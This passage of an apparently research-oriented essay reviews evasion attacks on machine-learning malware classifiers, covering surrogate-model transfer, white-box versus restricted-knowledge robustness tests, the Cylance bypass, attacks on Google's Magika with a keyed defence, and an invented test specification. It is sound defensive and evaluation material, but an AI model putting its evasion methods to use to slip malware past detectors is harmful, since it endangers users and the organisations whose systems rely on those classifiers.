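Ali and Eshete did not test evasion, but they argue that attacks that succeed on a close copy would "by transitivity" succeed on the target. Boutsikas and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Judging by their F1 values, their two models each classified more than 90% of ordinary files correctly, so they must have agreed on roughly 85% or more. Yet at most about 17% of the tree search's successes transferred. Agreement on ordinary files is weak evidence of agreement on altered ones, because the attacker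 searches for unusual files that the surrogate misclassifies.

Rigaki and Garcia (2022) measured both agreement and evasion in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*. Their attacker uses active learning, which means submitting the files whose labels are expected to improve the surrogate most. The best surrogates of publicly available classifiers agreed with their targets up to 99% of the time, using less than 4% as much data as the target's training set. For antivirus products, agreement also reached 99%, with fewer than 4,000 queries. Two models with unrelated mistakes would each need to be about 99.5% accurate to agree that often, so these surrogates had probably learned some of the targets' own behaviour.

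They then used the best surrogates to prepare evasive malware. Some of it evaded the targets, including antivirus products with and without an internet connection, but less often than malware prepared directly on the targets, even when the surrogate had very high agreement with the target.

Rigaki and Garcia still consider surrogates a good option for attackers, because attacking an antivirus product directly takes a long time and is easy to detect if the product is online. The number of queries saved depends on how many files are attacked. If a direct attack needs 60 queries per file, a surrogate that takes 4,000 queries to build reduces the total after about 67 files. The extraction queries can also be ordinary, unrelated files, so a defence that looks for series of similar files would find less, although the target would still flag many of the malicious ones.

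*Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Rigaki, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives more detail on the query budgets. The attacker had 25,000 queries for each public classifier and 4,000 for each of four antivirus products. For comparison, Rigaki also trained surrogates without selecting the files, using 200,000 and 140,000 queries. Most of the comparisons are at a false-positive rate of 1%, but those in which the attacker used EMBER files to copy classifiers trained on SOREL-20M are at 8% and 11%. Few vendors would accept so many false alarms, so these tests are weaker evidence of how closely a surrogate trained on another collection would match a product at its real threshold.

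### Why some attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation for attacks that use gradients. Let L be the target's loss on a malicious file, which rises as the target's output moves towards "benign". Let g be the gradient of L, a vector that shows how fast the loss rises with each feature, and let ĝ be the same vector for the surrogate. An attacker who may move the features by a distance of at most ε, and who can see only the surrogate, moves in the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises fastest:

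δ̂ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

For a small change, the target's loss then rises by about

ΔL ≈ δ̂ · g = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself, so the angle would be zero and the gain would be ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that the surrogate preserves.

Suppose there are two features, the target's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and ε is 0.1. A white-box attacker gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the gain is 0.48. If it is (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the gain is 0. Doubling the surrogate's gradient would not change these results, because only its direction matters.

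This helps explain how a surrogate with 61% accuracy could be useful against PDFrate. The surrogate's scores could be far too low on many files while the direction from malicious to benign was still roughly right. The formula is only an analogy here, because PDFrate's random forest has no gradient and the changes to the files were large.

The length of g depends only on the target. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, which fit their training data less closely, tend to have shorter gradients and to be harder to evade than more complex models of the same type. A defender can therefore choose a simpler model to make evasion harder, but a model that is too simple will also miss more ordinary malware.

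They also measured how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when they retrain it on different samples from the same source. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training set that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates vary less, and attacks built on them transferred better in the evasion tests. The difference was statistically significant for all five types of model they compared.

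Demontis and colleagues tested attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware. In the Android test, the attacker knew the features, never queried the target, and trained the surrogate on separate files from the same collection. The attack could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, and the target's threshold gave 0.5% false positives. On the digits, attacks transferred about as well when the surrogate was trained on a fifth of the attacker's data as when it was trained on all of it, and Demontis and colleagues report that the Android results confirm their main findings. A small amount of similar data may therefore be enough. But the attacker's data came from the same source as the target's, so the experiments don't show how well an attack transfers when the attacker's data comes from elsewhere. They also changed feature vectors instead of working apps.

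Transfer also depends on how far the attack lowers the surrogate's score. An attack can stop as soon as the surrogate classifies the file as benign, or it can use all the changes it is allowed to lower the score as far as possible. Demontis and colleagues used the second approach because earlier research had found that it transfers better. If a file scores just below the surrogate's threshold, a small disagreement between the models can put it above the target's.

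This may explain much of the difference between the PDFrate and EMBER results. Boutsikas and colleagues searched for the fewest changes that would flip the EMBER model's verdict, and the search usually stopped after one. Šrndić and Laskov's gradient attack on PDFrate changed about 45 features in almost every file and moved the files far past the surrogate's boundary. It transferred well even though its data were poorly matched, whereas the EMBER attack transferred poorly with well-matched data. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A direct test would keep the models and data the same and vary only when the attack stops.

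The theory applies less well to decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues still attacked random forests with samples prepared on other models. The forests were easy to fool on the digits, where the attack altered almost every feature a little. They were much more robust on Android malware, where the attack altered only a few features, because a few changes are unlikely to affect all of the trees.

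Researchers who control both models can calculate the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's without running any attack, and could report it alongside the agreement between the models. Attackers can't calculate this angle because they would need the target's gradient.

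## Which attacker a robustness test should assume

Researchers who test their own classifier can give the simulated attacker any information they like, including the gradients that a real attacker would have to estimate from a surrogate. Some argue that the simulated attacker should have all of this information, while others would limit it to what real attackers have.

### The argument for full knowledge

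The case for a white-box test has four steps:

1. A defender can't count on any particular detail of a classifier staying secret.
2. A fully informed attacker can do everything that a less informed attacker with the same abilities can do.
3. So if no fully informed attacker can evade the classifier, no less informed attacker can either.
4. A robustness test should therefore give the attacker full knowledge.

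Step 1 is a version of Kerckhoffs's principle. It requires only that the defender often can't tell whether a secret has leaked, not that every secret leaks. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the ranking of attackers who differ only in knowledge.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to an actual test, because a white-box attack that fails may simply be a poor attack. McFadden and colleagues found an example with Android malware. They hardened classifiers by retraining them on evasive samples made with either their own attack program, REPLICANT, or the older attack APG. Then they attacked the hardened classifiers with white-box versions of both. After hardening with REPLICANT, neither attack succeeded more than 17% of the time. Hardening with APG left the classifier over five times more vulnerable to REPLICANT, which a team that used APG for both the hardening and the test would have missed.

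The comparison is informative because, in the white-box tests, both attacks could read the target's scores, query it without limit, and choose from the same set of changes. McFadden and colleagues criticise earlier papers for introducing a new search strategy together with new kinds of changes, because readers then can't tell which produced the improvement. Giving attacks unequal information causes the same confusion, as Suya and colleagues found in papers on image classifiers.

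Defenders can reduce the risk of relying on a weak attack by running several and counting a file as evasive if any of them succeeds. Ponte and colleagues do this for each attacker they define. The resulting evasion rate is still only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, but a tighter one than any single attack gives.

McFadden and colleagues give two further reasons for using white-box attacks to measure hardening. Defenders have full access to their own model, so they can use the strongest attack available. And if the attacker can't see inside the model, a low success rate could mean either that the model is robust or that a good attack is hard to find without access. A white-box test rules out lack of access as the explanation, though the attack itself may still be weak.

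A more serious limitation is that step 3 applies only to classifiers that pass. For example, the best white-box attack might evade classifier A with 95% of the malware and classifier B with 90%, while an attacker who sees only labels might evade A with 10% and B with 40%. These rates are consistent with all four steps, which require only that the label-only rate not exceed the white-box rate for the same classifier. A vendor whose candidates all fail the white-box test still has to choose one, and the white-box results may favor the wrong one. Failure is still a useful warning, because it proves that evasive files exist within the permitted changes and that only missing information or a poor search keeps other attackers from finding them.

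### The argument for restricted knowledge

The opposing argument starts from what a test is for:

1. A robustness test should estimate how often the attackers a defender really faces would succeed.
2. Most of those attackers have neither the model's parameters nor its training data.
3. A test that provides this information therefore overstates their success.
4. Defenders who rely on the overstated figure may pay for protection against attacks that nobody makes and neglect the ones that occur.
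5. So a test should give the attacker only the access that real attackers have.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there are very few cases in which real adversaries used gradient attacks to harm a production system. They cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues write that the usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods, such as trying random variations of an image until one fools the classifier.

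This supports step 2 less than it seems to. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still have the complete model and prefer a simpler method. The record of known attacks is also incomplete, because nobody may notice a malicious file that evades detection. And attackers could change their methods, since stealing a model and computing gradients may become the easiest option left if defenders block the simpler ones.

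A defender can answer the last point by treating the assumption as temporary and repeating the test when circumstances change. But a test that restricts the attacker's knowledge doesn't show how vulnerable the classifier would be after a leak. To measure that, the defender has to rerun the test with an attacker who has the leaked information.

Step 4 has some experimental support. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift, the change in malware over time. AdvDA converts each PE file into an image and classifies the image. Each month, it retrains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones.

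The white-box attacker had the detector's parameters and gradients and could shift every value in the image by a small amount. The black-box attacker knew what type of features the detector used, could query it for scores, and used MalGuise, which produces working PE files. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five months and three false-positive rates from 0.5% to 2%, and the share of unaltered malware detected.

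| Detector | White-box, shifts up to 2/255 | White-box, shifts up to 8/255 | Black-box (MalGuise) | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Retrained on white-box samples with shifts up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Retrained on MalGuise samples | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

A defender who ran only the white-box test with small shifts would choose the detector in the middle row for its 3.2%, but that detector is no better than the undefended one against the attack that produces working malware. Its white-box protection also depends on the size of the shifts. Retraining on larger shifts reduced the 75.9% to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

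However, the two attackers differ in more than knowledge. The white-box attacker could change the whole image, and the result didn't have to correspond to a working program. The gap between 100% and 12.9% therefore doesn't measure how much knowing the parameters helps. Measuring that would require an attacker who knows everything about AdvDA but can make only MalGuise's changes. If that attacker succeeded 15% of the time, knowing the parameters would hardly matter, but a 90% success rate would mean the black-box test had missed a serious weakness.

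The 12.9% may also reflect a weak search. When Li, Akil and Bertino checked MalGuise against MalConv, it evaded detection more than 90% of the time. They suspect that AdvDA smooths out MalGuise's localised changes, leaving the search little signal to follow. A different search using the same changes might do better, so the objection about weak attacks applies to black-box tests too.

Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only files that all nine versions of the detector had detected before they were altered, a choice worth copying. At the same false-positive rate, each version has its own threshold and detects a different set of malware, so using the same files makes the versions comparable. However, this excludes malware that some versions missed, and evasion rates could be higher across all the malware each version detects.

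A detector that is regularly retrained also needs repeated robustness tests. McFadden and colleagues found that updating hardened Android classifiers on new samples restored the detection lost to drift but made the classifiers less robust, unless the updates also included evasive samples.

### Cylance: a model on the customer's computer

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published an attack on the antivirus product made by Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, says the researchers had the model because it shipped inside the product, could read the scores it gave to files, and knew parts of the design from patents and public talks. They wrote that they were not AI experts, and one of them told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

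Skylight Cyber reported success with all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability note, gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The note doesn't explain the difference, which could come from different malware, thresholds or product settings. Without a specification for each test, nobody can tell which figure better describes the risk to customers.

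BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed the word "universal", saying that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. But Skylight Cyber had run altered malware on machines with the product installed, and reported that no other part of it intervened. Both claims may be true. Even by Skylight's figures, the product caught some of the altered files, but its other components can't have given customers much protection against the files that Skylight ran.

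BlackBerry Cylance responded by adding checks for manipulated features, strengthening the model and removing the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to test the updated product. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the product caught every variation.

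This is good evidence that the update stopped the known attack. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who spends another week analysing the updated model, because the announcement doesn't mention whether SE Labs had or looked for the knowledge such an attacker would gain. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. It based this mainly on attacks in other fields and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes tampering harder.

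The case strongly supports the first step of the argument for full knowledge, at least for models that run on customers' computers. It also shows a problem with counting how many attackers have access to a model. Even if only a few people can extract a model, anyone can use what they publish. The CERT Coordination Center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could apply the bypass to any program they had. Those attackers would have counted as black-box attackers, yet they would have benefited from Skylight's white-box analysis.

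The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper also fits this case. Although the attackers had the whole model, Skylight's account of how they beat it involves no gradients.

### Magika: everything public except a key

Magika is a neural network that identifies file types rather than malware. Gmail uses it to help decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment. Malware that causes Magika to misidentify its file type may go to a scanner that isn't designed for it, which gives the malware a better chance of getting through.

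Google had published Magika's code and parameters. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail with Google's permission and confirmed that it was using the same parameters, so the white-box assumption was correct. By changing 13 bytes per file, they made Magika misidentify 90% of their files in seven common formats. They also got one malicious PDF delivered to a Gmail account they controlled. They had chosen a PDF that popular scanners didn't detect and took further steps to avoid Gmail's other filters, so this shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

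Nasr and colleagues next considered what Google could keep secret. Their attacker knew the architecture, the training method and the defence, and had data similar to Google's, but lacked the production model's parameters. Changing the production model's architecture, or the parts of a file that it reads, made it harder for attacks to transfer, but attackers could make up much of the loss by training more surrogates. Retraining on altered files worked against small changes but not larger ones. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training samples had up to ten changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15.

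The defence that worked best uses a secret key to scramble the selected bytes with one round of AES encryption before they reach the model, during both training and use. An attacker without the key can train surrogates only with other keys. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker 512 such surrogates, and attacks that changed 50 bytes still succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

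This test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as the white-box test does, but it withholds a small secret key that a real attacker would probably lack, as the restricted test withholds other information. The defender can replace the key after a leak, but must retrain the model to do so.

Whether the attacker would lack the key depends on where the model runs. Gmail's production model runs on Google's servers. Cylance's product scanned files offline, so if Cylance had protected its 2019 model this way, the key would have had to ship with the product, where Skylight could have looked for it.

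The 20% also applies only to transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the key could still succeed, and that attacking the target directly through queries works better than transfer. An evaluation of the key should therefore include one test in which the attacker can query the target, and another in which the attacker has the key, to estimate the damage from a leak.

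### Knowledge of a whole detection system

An attacker who knows everything about a static classifier may still know only part of the product that contains it. Ponte and colleagues argue that testing the classifier alone can make the product look weaker than it is, because an earlier stage may block the altered files, or stronger than it is, because attackers can concentrate on the files that get past every stage.

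Their four attackers know the signatures, the static model, both or neither. The standard version of their OBELISK detector sends every file to the sandbox unless the signatures match it or the static model classifies it as malicious. The signature stage stopped about 75% of the attacks by attackers who didn't know the signatures and about 25% of the attacks by those who did.

The attacker with the stolen static model but no signatures belongs to the first group. A white-box test of the static model alone would count many of this attacker's files as successes, even though signatures would block most of them. But a vendor reassured by the 75% would be relying on signatures that are often stored on customers' computers. If the attacker learns the signatures, the success rate doesn't rise by the full 50 points, because the later stages catch some of the additional files.

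The system-level test also exposed a weakness that wasn't visible in ordinary accuracy figures. The version of OBELISK that was fastest to train detected about 96% of unaltered malware at roughly 1% false positives, but it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the signatures and the static model. Its sandbox model had trained on only 3,373 reports, because the earlier stages had filtered out the rest. The standard version, whose sandbox model had trained on 67,611 reports, was the most robust in nearly all the tests, but it took at least four seconds per file on average.

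Even these results are optimistic about the system's robustness. Ponte and colleagues prepared the attacks against the early stages and then tested them on the whole system, because waiting for the sandbox after every query would have taken too long. An attacker who adjusted files based on the whole system's outputs would do at least as well.

### A worked specification

The following example and its numbers are invented. A mail provider wants to test a static PE classifier that runs on its servers. The provider has already hardened the classifier by retraining it on altered malware. The provider takes 1,000 malicious files that the classifier detects in their unaltered form, and specifies the attacker as follows.

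| Entry | Specification | Scope of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier labels a malicious PE file benign | This classifier, without the provider's signatures or sandbox |
| Features | The attacker has the exact list and the code that computes them | Attackers who know the features, so the result doesn't depend on hiding them |
| Model | The attacker knows that it uses boosted decision trees, but not the parameters | Attackers who haven't stolen the model |
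| Data and overlap | 200,000 recent files from public sources, of which 5% are also in the provider's training set | Attackers with recent and fairly similar data |
| Feedback | Hard label | Attackers who see only whether the classifier accepts a file |
| Threshold | Set for 0.1% false positives on recent benign files and unknown to the attacker | This threshold only |
| Queries | 20 per file, each chosen after the previous answer, with no penalties | Attackers whom the provider doesn't block sooner |
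| Permitted changes | Up to ten from a fixed list, after which the file must pass the same behaviour tests as before | Attackers limited to this list |
| Knowledge of the defence | The attacker knows about the retraining and which changes it covered | Attackers who have studied the defence |

The provider runs several attacks under these conditions, and at least one succeeds for 120 of the 1,000 files. An attacker matching all nine entries can therefore evade the classifier with at least 12% of this malware. The true share could be higher, because an attack the provider didn't try might succeed on some of the other 880 files.

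To find out which assumptions matter, the provider changes one entry at a time and keeps the same 1,000 files.

| Changed entry | New value | Files that evade |
|---|---|---|
| None | As specified | 120 |
| Goal | Get past the signatures too | 40 |
| Features | A third of the target's features are missing from the attacker's list | 112 |
| Model | The attacker has the parameters | 310 |
| Data and overlap | Files from 2018 or earlier, none in the training set | 105 |
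| Feedback | Score and label | 135 |
| Threshold | Set for 1% false positives | 70 |
| Queries | None before the final submission | 50 |
| Permitted changes | One additional kind, which the retraining didn't cover | 560 |
| Knowledge of the defence | The attacker doesn't know about the retraining | 80 |

The attacker must be free to choose a new method for each run. An attack designed to use only labels would gain nothing from scores, so the provider might wrongly conclude that revealing scores is harmless. When a run gives the attacker more information, the provider should also count any file that evaded the classifier in the original run. Otherwise, a badly designed white-box attack could make it look as if knowing the parameters hurts the attacker.

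The additional kind of change has by far the largest effect, so the provider would probably gain more from including it in the next round of retraining than from any effort to keep information secret. Judging by the run with the parameters, model theft would let another 190 files through, which may justify keeping the model off customers' computers.

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% reduces the number of evasive files from 120 to 70 but produces ten times as many false alarms. The 40 files that get past the signatures show what an attacker can do without knowing the signatures. Given the OBELISK results, the provider should repeat that run with an attacker who knows them.

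Three of the differences may be chance. If the runs were independent samples of 1,000 files, the difference between two success rates near 12% would have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

Differences of up to about 29 files could then be due to chance, and the differences from changing features, data and feedback all fall within that range. Because the runs use the same files, the provider can get a more precise answer by counting how many files switched from failure to success and how many switched the other way.

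Changing one entry at a time can also miss combinations. Scores let only 15 more files through when the attacker has 20 queries per file. Suppose that 500 queries with labels let 30 more through. If the two effects simply added up, an attacker with both would evade the classifier with

120 + 15 + 30 = 165 files

But a search guided by scores may need a few hundred queries to make progress, and a run that combines scores with a high query limit might give 380. A provider that plans to show scores to customers with high query limits needs to test that combination before deciding that scores make little difference.
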